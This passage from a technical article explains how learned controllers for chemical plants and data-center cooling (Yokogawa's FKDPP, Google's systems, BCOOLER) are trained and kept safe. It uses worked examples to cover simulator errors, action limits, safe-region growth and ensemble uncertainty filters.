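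The "factorial" part of FKDPP is for plants with many valves. With five possible movements per valve, two valves have 25 combinations and ten have almost 10 million. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, split the action space into factors and used a faster approximation of the kernel. On a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, their version learned a stable policy that performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. Both training and testing took place in a simulator, so the result is evidence that the algorithm can handle a large plant, but not that its policies will work on a real one.

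FKDPP inherits a limit on the size of each policy update from dynamic policy programming, the method on which KDPP is based. The limit is a penalty for departing from the previous policy. Its size is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, divided by a constant η. With this penalty, the best new policy is

π_new(*a*|*s*) ∝ π_old(*a*|*s*) · exp(η *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

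where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, and *Q* is the predicted total reward. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between opening a valve and closing it, and the predicted reward for opening is higher by 10. With η = 1, the next policy would open the valve 99.995% of the time. With η = 0.01, the value Cui used in simulations, it would do so 52.5% of the time.

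Small updates help because estimates from few samples are unreliable, and a large change based on a bad estimate can ruin a policy that was improving. Cui tested this on the task of swinging a simulated pendulum upright. A standard algorithm without the penalty often failed to settle and needed trials twice as long to reach the same reward.

The penalty compares each policy only with the one before, so it slows the exploitation of simulator errors but does not prevent it. If the simulator keeps giving the valve opening an advantage of 10 that does not exist in the plant, thirty updates at η = 0.01 still raise its share from 50% to about 95%.

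Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021), in *Cautious Policy Programming*, note that algorithms with a KL penalty can still produce a policy worse than the previous one, and they add a rule that adjusts the size of each update to prevent this. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* applies a similar mechanism to the simulated chemical plant, so that the policy improves steadily even with poorly chosen parameters. Preventing bad updates matters most when an algorithm learns on real equipment, because a bad intermediate policy does no damage in a simulator.

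According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written by a Yokogawa vice president, FKDPP needed about 30 learning trials on the simulator. Learning that quickly would be valuable on a real plant, but it isn't evidence that the simulator was accurate, because FKDPP would learn a wrong policy just as quickly from an inaccurate one.

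### What the reward function contributes

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute published a complete reward function for the three-tank rig. In this experiment, which Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, describe, water ran from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one. KDPP controlled the valve that fed the top tank and had to keep the bottom tank 30% full. Every two seconds it changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points and received the reward

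*R* = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|).

A level of 30% earned 3 points, and a level of 20% or 40% earned 2. Each trial started with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 steps, after which the algorithm updated its policy. Thirty trials took about four hours on the real equipment. The finished controller opened the valve fully at first and began closing it before the level reached 30%, which nobody had programmed it to do. It settled in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID loop, but was less accurate afterward, averaging 31.4% compared with the PID loop's 29.96%.

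The algorithm needed several consecutive sets of sensor readings at each step as well as the reward, because a single set can't show whether the water is rising or falling. When it received only one set per step, the water level varied widely and often failed to settle. With four sets per step, the ten repetitions of the experiment gave almost the same result.

The column needed a more complicated reward because its controller had conflicting aims. Process engineers know how far the level can move before product quality drops, so they can say how heavily to penalize each deviation. A penalty that starts well before the danger point also keeps the policy near normal operation, where a simulator is most likely to be accurate. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like to reduce this to about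 2%.

But during training, the algorithm computes the reward from simulated readings. If the rig had been a simulation that predicted a level of 29% when the real tank would have stood at 20%, the algorithm would have received 2.9 points for behavior worth 2.0. The policy would be wrong even though the reward formula was correct, so building knowledge into the reward function can't replace an accurate simulator.

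### The model that ignored the actions

BCOOLER had to learn from the cooling plant itself. A reading every five minutes gives about 300 examples a day, and the facility manager expected BCOOLER to match the conventional controller within a few weeks. At the start, nearly all the data came from the conventional controller.

The predictions of BCOOLER's early model often didn't depend on the actions, even though the model's average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, was low. Luo and colleagues discovered this when they changed the actions in the model's inputs and the predictions often stayed the same.

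The conventional controller always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so a model could predict just as accurately from the state alone, without using the actions.

A simplified plant with invented numbers shows why the problem can't be detected from the records. Suppose the plant's power use in kilowatts is 0.5*L* + 40*n*, where *L* is the cooling load in tons and *n* is the number of pumps running. The rule-based controller always runs one pump per 200 tons. Model A predicts 0.7*L* and ignores the pumps. Model B predicts 0.9*L* − 40*n*.

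| Load (tons) | Pumps | In the records? | True power (kW) | Model A (kW) | Model B (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | Yes | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 400 | 2 | Yes | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| 600 | 3 | Yes | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| 400 | 1 | No | 240 | 280 | 320 |
| 400 | 3 | No | 320 | 280 | 240 |

Both models fit the records perfectly, and a thousand more records from the same controller would not reveal the errors in either. With model A, a search for the lowest power finds no difference between running one pump and three. With model B, the search turns on all three pumps because the model predicts a saving of 40 kW, but the plant uses 40 kW more.

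If a prediction of water temperature failed in the same way, the check on the temperature limit would either let every setpoint through or reject them all.

### Four remedies

The BCOOLER team's first remedy was a better test of its models. Using the historical data and help from cooling experts, the team wrote down a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce. For example, at a load of about 200 tons in mild weather, two chillers used more power than one, but at 800 tons they used less. To test a model, the team took a recorded situation, changed only one action, and compared the change in the prediction with the expected change. The team then scaled the errors to be comparable, averaged them across all the relationships, and used the average as the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

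The test would catch models A and B at once, since removing a pump should lower the predicted power by 40 kW. But it covers only relationships that people already know, and it changes one action at a time, while the controller changes up to twelve together. The average can also hide a serious error. A model with an error of 0.1 on 29 relationships and 3.0 on the thirtieth scores 0.197, slightly better than a model with an error of 0.2 on all thirty. An optimizer could do far more harm with the first model, because it would tend to exploit the one relationship that is badly wrong.

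The second remedy was to give the model fewer inputs. The team started with the actions that directly affected each prediction and added only a few readings about the state of the plant. Altogether they used 50 of the 176 available readings. With fewer readings that could stand in for an action, the model had to use the action itself. This sometimes raised its average squared error, which the team accepted because the model captured cause and effect better.

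This remedy takes judgment, because leaving out the wrong reading creates a new error. Without the load as an input, a model of the invented plant would predict that each extra pump adds 140 kW, when a pump really uses 40 kW. The other 100 kW comes from the higher load that made the controller turn the pump on. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by using experts' knowledge of the equipment.

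Different predictions also need different inputs. The flow of water depends mostly on the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, but energy use depends on almost every action. The third remedy therefore divided the network into submodels, each with its own inputs. The divided network matched the expected relationships much better than the original.

Even then, the model could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. This error mattered because the pumps use a lot of power. The fourth remedy was to discard the conventional controller's data and train only on data collected while BCOOLER was in control, although there was only about a tenth as much of it. BCOOLER varied its actions much more than the conventional controller did, partly through deliberate exploration. In the invented plant, a few hours at 400 tons with one pump or three would be enough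 to rule out both wrong models.

Luo and colleagues hypothesize that discarding data helped because the fixed rules tied the pumps so closely to other conditions that the model couldn't separate their effects. They did not measure how much any of the four remedies improved the live results. Each comparison would have meant running two versions side by side through similar weather, and the experiments were too short for that. The evidence for the remedies comes from the model tests and the team's experience running the plant.

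The team also had to clean data from sensors that were stuck at one value, jumped suddenly, gave physically impossible readings, or used different units from the constraints. A unit mismatch can disable a constraint. If the upper limit is 48°F but the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 49.4°F appears as 9.7 and passes. Automatic checks caught many of these problems during operation, but the team noticed others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the plant had switched it off.

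### Whether retraining corrects exploited errors

BCOOLER retrained its model daily, which suggests that exploited errors should correct themselves, because exploiting an error produces the data the model was missing. In the 49°F example, the sensor would record the warm water, the model would learn from that overnight, and the next day the search would reject 49°F.

Retraining the model on new data works best for actions nobody had tried before. After a month the model has about 10,000 examples, and one day at 49°F adds fewer than 300. But if those are the only examples at that setpoint, no older examples conflict with them.

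However, this works only for errors in one direction. If the model wrongly predicts that a safe setpoint will overheat the water, the controller never tries it, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct the mistake. BCOOLER's deliberate exploration didn't solve this, because it explored only among actions that had already passed the check on predicted outcomes. The error can therefore persist, though it only reduces savings.

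Self-correction also works only if the plant can tolerate the controller's mistakes, since the controller has to make each one at least once. With daily retraining and a decision every five minutes, it could make the same mistake up to 288 times before it is next retrained. Luo and colleagues say that small violations of the outcome constraints were permissible in their buildings. People in a shopping center may not notice if the water is slightly warm for a few hours, but if a chemical plant made impure butadiene for that long, it couldn't ship the batch.

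Retraining brings a model's predictions closer to the sensor readings even when those readings are wrong, so the sensors must be accurate too. BCOOLER, for example, set a chiller to 47°F to compensate for a sensor offset. Luo and colleagues assume that the main supply sensor was correct, in which case the water was within its 45°F limit. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would really have been at 47°F, and each new day of readings would still have shown it within the limit.

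Finally, the plant has to change slowly. Daily retraining can keep up as scale, dirt, biological growth and corrosion foul a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years. But cleaning the exchangers restores their efficiency at once, and recalibrating a drifted sensor shifts its readings abruptly. The software that turned BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands also changed several times during the experiment.

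A model trained on all past data can be slow to adjust to a sudden change, because the old data contradict the new. Suppose a technician removes a 2°F sensor offset after 30 days of operation. A simple model that estimates the offset as the average over all its data would still put it at 1.94°F one day after the removal, 1.5°F after ten days and 1°F after 30 days. A neural network might adapt faster if other readings revealed the change, but BCOOLER's daily training still used all the data collected so far, except what the team had excluded. Training only on the last week would correct the error faster, but the model would forget how the plant behaves in other weather.

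### A policy that stays fixed between revisions

Engineers train a version of Yokogawa's controller, test it and leave it in place until they have a better one, rather than having it retrain itself every night. A faulty sensor therefore can't corrupt the policy overnight, and the version in control is the one that people checked. But a fixed policy that exploits an error in its simulator will keep doing so until somebody notices and revises the policy.

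A fixed policy can still cope with some changes in the plant, because it responds to current readings. If a fouled heat exchanger supplies less heat and the liquid level begins to move, the policy readjusts the valves. PID loops with fixed settings tolerate moderate changes for the same reason. But a fixed policy can't detect that a different balance of steam and waste heat has become better, or that a sensor has drifted.

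Yokogawa cited the model's continued use after the plant modifications as evidence of this robustness. But according to the company's later customer story, a new and more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown, with changes based on data from the controller's first period of operation. Perhaps the old version would still have worked and the engineers replaced it only because they had a better one, but neither account reports a test of the unchanged model on the modified plant. The column's long record therefore comes from a controller that engineers revised at least once. The plant's staff were also preparing another version, and planned to return to the current one if the new one didn't work.

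Yokogawa's newer approach brings the two strategies closer together. In PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a refining trade publication, the company describes training FKDPP in a simulator generated by deep learning from two years of a plant's process history. This could save much of the work of building a simulator from design information. But the history comes from whatever controlled the plant before, as BCOOLER's first data did. Operators who adjust valves by hand probably vary their actions more than fixed rules do, which would help. Where they always responded to the same conditions the same way, a simulator learned from their records could fit the history well and still mispredict the effect of a valve position they never used.

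## Limits on the actions the controller may take

Even a carefully built model will be wrong about some setpoint or valve position that nobody has tried. An action limit can block such a command regardless of what the model predicts.

### Forms of action limit

The simplest limit is a fixed range, *L* ≤ *a* ≤ *H*, where *a* is the command. A step limit restricts how much the command can change from one control interval to the next, |*a*[*t*] − *a*[*t*−1]| ≤ Δ. This protects the machinery from sudden changes and gives operators time to notice a bad trend.

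A linked limit restricts a command based on other commands or a sensor reading. For example, a plant might have to run at least as many condenser water pumps as chillers, because the condenser water carries away the heat that the chillers remove. Linked limits can exclude combinations that separate ranges allow. If the setpoint may be anything from 40 to 50°F and one to three chillers may run, the ranges allow 49°F with one chiller on a hot afternoon, even if the plant has never run that way.

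Engineers can also set limits tighter than the equipment requires, to keep the plant within a narrow range of conditions that its records cover well. This reduces the savings. In the 49°F example, the best safe setpoint is 47°F, where energy use is 98. A cap at 46°F raises energy use to 100, but the controller never has to rely on the model above 46°F.

### What an action limit can guarantee

Software can reject any command that breaks an action limit, so only bugs and, for some linked limits, faulty sensors can cause a violation. Compliance with an outcome limit also depends on the weather, the cooling load and the accuracy of the model. Luo and colleagues therefore guaranteed that BCOOLER would never break any of its 59 action constraints, but made no such guarantee for its 24 outcome constraints.

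BCOOLER enforced the action constraints while building its list of candidate actions. It chose values for one setting at a time and dropped those that broke a limit before moving on to the next setting. Even a coarse grid with four values for each continuous setting gives on the order of 10 million combinations, and the limits typically cut this to about 100,000.

Luo and colleagues preferred this search to a neural network that outputs an action directly, partly because a network's outputs are hard to keep within so many limits at once. Software can clip a single command to its range, but when the limits are linked, clipping one command can put another outside its limits.

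The guarantee covers the command and says nothing about the plant's response. To get from one to the other, somebody has to know how the plant behaves. The small system that Lu and colleagues constructed, in which a safe-looking first action makes a violation unavoidable, is simple enough to show this. The quantity *x* has a limit of 1 and follows

*x*[*t*+1] = *x*[*t*]/2 + *u*[*t*−1],

so each command *u* takes effect one step late. Suppose an engineer caps every command at 1/2. If *x* starts at or below 1, its next value is at most 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the same holds at every later step. The cap keeps *x* within its limit forever, and the controller doesn't have to predict anything.

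But the engineer derived that cap from the equation. If *x* really kept 60% of its value at each step instead of 50%, a constant command of 1/2 would drive it to 1.25. The protection therefore still depends on a model, though one the engineer worked out separately from the controller's. If the controller also checks its own predictions, a bad command gets through only when both models are wrong about it.

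### The limits in the deployments

Gamble and Gao write that the team behind the 2018 version of Google's data-center controller "purposefully constrained the system's optimisation boundaries to a narrower operating regime". They say this gave up some energy savings to put safety and reliability first, and that the team planned to widen the boundaries later. The savings of around 30% that they report were achieved within the narrower boundaries. They don't give the boundaries or estimate the lost savings, so an outsider can't tell how much narrower the regime was than the plant could have tolerated.

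The BCOOLER paper is more specific. It lists the ranges of all twelve actions at one of the two sites, including these:

| Action | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature setpoint, each of three chillers | 40 to 52°F |
| Cooling tower temperature setpoint | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Chilled-water pressure difference | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Chillers running in normal (mechanical) cooling | 0 to 3 |
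| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |

These ranges are wide. The chiller setpoint could go up to 52°F, while Luo and colleagues elsewhere mention a supply-water limit of 45°F (they don't say whether both figures come from the same building). Such a range would allow the 49°F command. It looks designed to keep each machine within its normal capabilities, and would do little to protect against a model that misjudges water temperature near the supply-water limit.

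The twelve ranges account for at most 24 of the 59 constraints, counting each minimum and maximum separately. The others must have taken other forms, but Luo and colleagues don't list them, saying only that the action constraints interacted in complex ways. Each continuous setting could change only in whole multiples of a fixed increment, which matched the precision of the equipment, and only up to a maximum step. The paper doesn't give the size of either. BCOOLER's search also sampled more candidates close to the current setting than far from it.

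Google's server-floor controller needed limits from its first minute, because it began with a model that predicted no change in temperature or pressure whatever it did. Lazic and colleagues give the rule for each command during the three hours of random exploration:

*u*[*t*+1] = max(*L*, min(*H*, *u*[*t*] + *v*)),

where *v* is a random number between −Δ and Δ. The minimum and maximum keep the command between *L* and *H*, and Δ limits the change in each 30-second step. The team based the ranges on historical data from the floor. Without such data, they suggest starting with a conservative range and gradually expanding it. Their reason for the step limit was that large changes can wear out the hardware.

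The same limits still applied once the controller began to optimize. Lazic and colleagues replaced the random *v* with Δ·tanh(*z*), where *z* is the number the optimizer adjusts. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of *z* gives a command within both limits.

A setting within the historical range can still be unsafe if conditions differ from those in which it was used before. The PID loops may have run a fan slowly only when nearby servers were cool, but a random walk can slow the same fan when they are hot. One reviewer of Lazic and colleagues' paper asked whether safety during exploration came only from limiting the steps, or whether the team also monitored temperatures at critical points. The published reviews mention a reply but don't reproduce it, and the paper describes only the limits on the commands.

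The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, March 2021), a Japanese government document on machine learning in industrial plants, gives the rules for Yokogawa's distillation column. The controller's output must stay within a range that corresponds to the equipment's "allowable safety operating specifications". The summary dates from ten months before the 35-day run and describes a system whose suggestions an operator could accept or refuse. It lists the limit as a design requirement and reports no test of it.

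The requirement for the ENEOS and Preferred Networks system at Kawasaki is almost the same, although the summary already describes that system's output as going straight to the plant.

By 2026, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials was describing "rule-based limits" on the column's controller, according to Control Global. The government summary, Yokogawa's announcements and the report of Sakura's talk don't give the permitted range of either valve, the largest movement allowed per step or any rule linking the two valves. The omission matters more here than it would for a cooling plant, because this controller makes no forecast that engineers could check. If operators normally kept a valve between 35% and 55%, for example, "rule-based limits" could mean a range of 30% to 60%, which would rule out most untested behavior, or a range of 0% to 100%, which would rule out nothing.

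### Growing the permitted region from one safe action

Fixed limits require somebody to decide in advance how far the controller may go. Lu and colleagues developed a way to calculate the limits from data. Their method starts from a single command *u*\* that engineers already know is safe to keep using. In a data center, for example, *u*\* could be running the fans fast with plenty of cold water, which is expensive but keeps the air cool.

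The method makes several assumptions. The plant must be linear, so that the next state is *Ax* + *Bu* plus noise, and the noise must be Gaussian (following a bell curve) and independent from one step to the next. The plant must also be stable, meaning that it settles down under a constant command. The calculation then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate *A* and *B* from the data so far, and compute a bound ε on the error of the estimates that holds with, say, 95% probability. The bound has the form ε = *K*σ/√(*n*λ), where σ is the size of the noise, *n* is the number of records, λ measures how varied they are, and *K* depends on the chosen probability and the number of variables.
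2. Consider all commands within a distance δ of the safe one, ‖*u* − *u*\*‖ ≤ δ.
3. Find the largest δ for which the expected state stays within its limits at every step, for every *A* and *B* within ε of the estimates and every sequence of commands from the region.
4. Explore freely inside that region, add the new records, and start again with a smaller ε.

Because the third step covers whole sequences, the controller can combine commands from the region in any order without checking each plan separately.

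The region grows as the model's error shrinks. Suppose the 49°F plant has only one setting, and a setpoint of 44°F is known to give water at 44.4°F. Each further degree warms the water by an estimated 1.0°F, with an error of at most *e*. In the worst case, raising the setpoint by δ degrees gives water at 44.4 + (1 + *e*)δ, so δ can be at most 3.6/(1 + *e*) if the water is to stay within 48°F. With *e* = 0.5, the controller may raise the setpoint to 46.4°F, and with *e* = 0.05, to 47.4°F. By the formula for ε, cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many records.

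If the real plant were nonlinear and the water warmed by 2°F for each degree the setpoint rose above 46°F, a setpoint of 47.4°F would give water at 49.2°F. The region grows gradually, so records from just above 46°F might reveal the change soon enough, but the error bound does not account for it.

Lu and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on a modified model of one air handling unit from a Google data center, with two commands and a ten-minute horizon. The permitted region shrank quickly as the model error grew. Once the error exceeded about 2.15% of the size of the model's coefficients, the algorithm permitted only *u*\*. A controller that repeats one command can't learn what other commands do, so in practice the method needs a small region around *u*\* that engineers already know to be safe.

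In a second simulation, the controller explored for 20,000 time steps, about a week on a single unit. The calculated bound on the error was 0.0305, while the actual error was 0.0075. When the algorithm grew as many as 14 overlapping regions instead of one, the bound fell to 0.0224 and the actual error to 0.0045. The bound was four to five times the actual error, which kept the regions smaller than they needed to be.

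The tests were too lenient in other respects. They considered only the expected state, and if the expected temperature is exactly at the limit, noise pushes the real temperature over it about half the time. Lu and colleagues found their exact worst-case bound too conservative to be useful, so they instead tested an algorithm that searches for a model and a sequence of commands that would break a limit. The algorithm accepts the region if it finds none, but it can miss a violation that exists.

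Several of the same researchers worked on the live server-floor controller, but the account of that system describes only fixed ranges and step limits. The published evidence for the growing region therefore comes only from simulation.

### Small steps that add up to a violation

A step limit restricts how fast a command can change, but without a limit on its range, repeated steps can still take it to any value. On Yokogawa's three-tank rig, the valve could move at most 3 percentage points every two seconds, but it could still go from fully closed to fully open in 68 seconds. In the 49°F plant, a limit of 0.5°F per five minutes would let the setpoint climb from 44 to 49°F in 50 minutes.

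Delays make this worse, as the system from Lu and colleagues shows. Suppose *x* starts at 0.5, the previous command was 0, and a limit lets the command rise by at most 0.1 per step.

| Step | Command | *x* after the step (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| 7 | Any | 1.01 |

After the sixth step *x* is still well within its limit, but the violation is already unavoidable because the sixth command has not yet taken effect. A cap of 0.5 on the command would have prevented the violation. The step limit does bound the damage done during a delay. If warm water takes 15 minutes to reach the sensor in the 49°F plant, the setpoint can rise by at most another 1.5°F before the first sign of trouble appears.

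BCOOLER could not turn chillers on and off more than once every two hours, a limit meant to protect them. If it turned one off during a quiet morning and demand then rose, the limit could force the remaining chillers to carry the load for the rest of the two hours, even though the controller had obeyed all its action constraints. The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so it couldn't detect this risk.

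Luo and colleagues responded by using hand-written rules, based on expert knowledge and historical data, to set how many chillers to run. The model chose the other settings given that number. They also kept BCOOLER from controlling the order in which the chillers took turns running, because the effects of that order lasted for weeks. These limits, the strictest on actions in the project, prevented the optimizer from exploiting errors in predictions about the two decisions, but also gave up any savings it could have made by controlling them.

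### Limits that leave no permitted action

Adding too many limits can leave the controller with no action that satisfies all of them, even if each limit is sensible. A hypothetical plant with three cooling towers might have three rules: run three chillers when demand is high, run at least as many condenser water pumps as chillers, and run no more pumps than there are towers in service. On a hot day with one tower out of service, the first two rules require three pumps, but the third allows only two.

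The facility managers helped draw up a list of constraints specially for BCOOLER. Several times, filtering out the actions that violated these constraints left no candidates, and the plant went back to its conventional controller. The team traced the problem to groups of conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them.

Some of the limits also changed with conditions. Luo and colleagues give the formula for one outcome constraint on a temperature, which nests a maximum and two minimums over six other values, some measured and some chosen by the manager. The formula seems to set the limit 3 degrees above a target that varies between two values as conditions change, and to cap the result at a fixed maximum. With plausible numbers, the limit could be 50°F on a mild day and 47°F on a hot one. Limits like this can be compatible for weeks and then conflict when the weather changes, so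 a check before startup may miss the conflict.

The team found other limits that were too strict by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional controller. Several times, the conventional controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The team then worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

There is a good argument for widening the limits to include actions the conventional controller has used without trouble. The plant can evidently tolerate them, at least under the conditions in which they were used, and the records show what happened. But the conventional controller may have used a 49°F setpoint only on cool nights. If engineers raise the upper limit to 49°F, the learned controller can also use that setpoint on hot afternoons, which the records don't cover. A limit that allows 49°F only at low load would match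 the evidence more closely. Luo and colleagues don't say which kind of change they made.

The comparison also identifies the limits that the optimizer's model predicts would be most beneficial to cross. Some of these are too tight, but others may only look too tight because the model is wrong about the actions they rule out. Relaxing those would remove protection where the controller needs it. The fact that BCOOLER would choose an action is therefore no evidence that the action is safe, and any decision to relax a limit has to be based on the conventional controller's record and the engineers' judgment.

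Limits that are too tight are easier to find than limits that are too loose. An overly tight limit leaves the controller with no allowed actions or with visibly worse choices than under the old rules, and both problems prompted repairs at BCOOLER's sites. A limit that is too loose causes no symptoms until the controller uses the extra room and the plant responds badly. Luo and colleagues report relaxing limits and resolving conflicts between them, but don't describe searching for limits that needed tightening.

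## Rejecting actions the model is unsure about

Action limits as wide as BCOOLER's would let a bad 49°F command through. A controller can also reject a command because its model has too little data to predict the result. This requires a measure of uncertainty, which an ordinary neural network doesn't provide, because it outputs a single temperature whether the setpoint appears in its training data often or never.

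### Disagreement between networks

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble indicates how uncertain the model is. BCOOLER used ten networks with the same architecture, and Luo and colleagues gave each one different random starting weights and a different ordering of the training data. Training pushes the networks toward the same prediction where the records contain many examples, but their predictions can differ where examples are few, because many different curves fit the records equally well there.

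The controller uses the average of the ten predictions, μ, as its forecast and their standard deviation, σ, as its uncertainty. In the 49°F plant, the ten networks might all predict between 44.3 and 44.5°F for a setpoint of 44°F, but their predictions for a setpoint of 49°F might range from 46 to 50°F. The average for 49°F could still be 47.8°F, just within the limit, but the wide spread would show that this forecast is unreliable.

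### Google's rule and DeepMind's patent

Uncertainty estimation was one of eight safety mechanisms in Google's 2018 data-center controller. Gamble and Gao write that the software calculated its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and eliminated those with low confidence. They don't give the formula, the threshold or the share of actions removed.

*Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, describes a system of this kind in more detail. The software first divides every setting into discrete values, such as valve positions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and forms every combination. As in the 2016 recommendation system, separate networks, which the patent calls constraint models, forecast temperature and pressure. The software then removes any combination whose predicted temperature or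 pressure breaks a limit.

An ensemble of networks then predicts the power usage effectiveness (PUE) that each remaining combination would produce. Each network trains on its own random sample of the plant's records, drawn with replacement, so some records appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The networks may also have different architectures.

The patent describes two ways to rank the combinations. The pessimistic ranking adds a multiple of σ to the predicted PUE, and the optimistic one subtracts it. Suppose the multiple is 1, action A has a predicted PUE of 1.10 with a σ of 0.01, and action B has 1.09 with a σ of 0.03. Lower is better, so A comes first in the pessimistic ranking (1.11 against 1.12) and B comes first in the optimistic one (1.06 against 1.09). The controller uses the pessimistic ranking for normal operation and the optimistic one to explore.

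This is weaker than the rule Gamble and Gao describe, which eliminates an uncertain action however large its predicted saving. A penalty only lowers the action's rank, so a large enough predicted saving can outweigh it. If B's predicted PUE were 1.07, B would rank first even in the pessimistic ranking. The patent also applies the penalty to efficiency and doesn't specify a similar margin for the constraint models. But a patent can cover designs that nobody uses, so it doesn't establish what ran in Google's data centers.

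### BCOOLER's selection rule

For BCOOLER, Luo and colleagues publish the whole procedure. Every five minutes, the controller goes through these steps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action constraints.
2. Each of the ten networks takes the 50 current readings and the 12 proposed settings and makes 25 predictions. One is the average power use over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values that the sensors with outcome constraints will reach in that time.
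3. For each of the 25 quantities, the controller computes μ and σ across the ten networks.
4. It keeps an action only if μ + ασ ≤ *u* for every outcome constraint, where *u* is the limit and α sets the size of the safety margin. For a minimum, the margin runs the other way.
5. In 95% of cases, it chooses the remaining action with the lowest value of μ + ασ for power use.
6. In the other 5%, it explores by choosing at random among the remaining actions, with a preference for low values of μ − ασ for power use.

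Luo and colleagues set α to 1. A full list of candidates requires a million network evaluations for each decision.

The following invented example has three candidates and a limit of 45°F on the water temperature.

| Action | Water temperature, μ and σ (°F) | μ + σ (°F) | Result | Power, μ and σ (kW) | Normal score (kW) | Exploring score (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2, 0.5 | 44.7 | Kept | 300, 5 | 305 | 295 |
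| B | 43.9, 1.4 | 45.3 | Rejected | 290, 10 | None | None |
| C | 44.0, 0.6 | 44.6 | Kept | 296, 15 | 311 | 281 |

Action B has the coolest predicted water and the lowest predicted power use, but the controller rejects it because the networks' temperature predictions differ too much. In normal operation it then chooses A over C, even though C's predicted power use is 4 kW lower, because the networks' power predictions vary more for C.

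Luo and colleagues used a hard cutoff instead of a single penalty formula combining energy use and constraint violations, because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. With a cutoff, the facility manager only has to name the limit.

The cutoff can also switch the learned controller off. If the networks disagreed strongly about every candidate action, perhaps because a faulty sensor produced readings unlike any in the records, the fourth step would reject them all and the conventional controller would take over.

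### Exploring without relaxing the constraints

When BCOOLER explores, it favors actions whose power use is uncertain but still penalizes uncertainty about water temperature. This is sensible because a wrong guess about power wastes a little electricity for five minutes, while a wrong guess about temperature can break a limit.

In the example, exploration favors C only slightly. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × score), where the score is the negative of the number in the last column and β is 0.01. If the scores are in kilowatts, which Luo and colleagues don't specify, the controller would choose C in 53% of exploratory decisions and A in 47%. With β this small, exploration spreads widely over the permitted actions. About 14 of the 288 decisions in a full day would be exploratory.

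BCOOLER never explores B. The filter would permit B only if the networks' disagreement about its water temperature fell from 1.4 to 1.1°F, and that can happen only through training on similar actions that the filter already permits. The permitted region can therefore grow outward from well-known settings, as in the method that Lu and colleagues tested in simulation, but without their calculated bound on the model's error.

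### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

The filter stops a violation only if the margin is larger than the gap between the prediction and the limit. In the 49°F plant, the limit is 48°F and the model predicts 47.8°F for a 49°F setpoint, so a σ just above 0.2°F is enough to block it. The search then moves to a 48°F setpoint, for which the model predicts 47.3°F and the plant delivers 48.4°F. To block that setpoint, σ has to exceed 0.7°F, almost two-thirds of the actual error of 1.1°F. The disagreement σ can therefore be smaller than the error, but it has to be large where the error is large.

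σ is small if all the networks make the same mistake. If all ten networks completely ignored the actions, as BCOOLER's early models often did, every one of the 100,000 candidates would have the same μ and σ, and the filter couldn't distinguish a setpoint that the plant used every day from one it had never used.

Networks that make different mistakes are much safer than networks that all make the same one. In the invented plant whose pumps use 40 kW each, two wrong models fitted the records perfectly. At a load of 400 tons, running three pumps really takes 320 kW, but model A predicts 280 and model B predicts 240. If five networks learned A and five learned B, the average would be 260 kW and σ would be 20, for a normal score of 260 + 20 = 280. The usual two pumps also score 280, because all ten networks predict 280 kW and σ is zero. The penalty therefore cancels the imaginary saving. If all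 ten networks learned model B, σ would be zero for three pumps too, and they would score 240, so the imaginary saving would remain.

Which of these cases is more typical depends on how the networks behave outside their training data, and recent experiments are discouraging. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested an ensemble on a simple curve, 1/*r*², outside the training range of *r*. The average error was 2.42, and the networks' disagreement was only about 9% of that. The networks used rectified linear units, which build a curve from straight pieces, so outside the training range they all continued in a straight line in the same direction. The paper calls this "consensus without competence". DeepMind's patent lists rectified linear units among its techniques, but Luo and colleagues don't say whether BCOOLER used them.

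*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) tested an ensemble of ten networks, the same size as BCOOLER's, that predicted how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. A band of 2σ on either side of the average prediction should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but it did so only 42% of the time. In two of the five test crashes, it did so only 5% or 6% of the time, because nine of the networks predicted nearly the same wrong curve. In the other three, coverage was about 65%, largely because one badly trained network disagreed with the rest and widened the band. It's not reassuring that the better results depended on a training failure, though five crashes are a small test.

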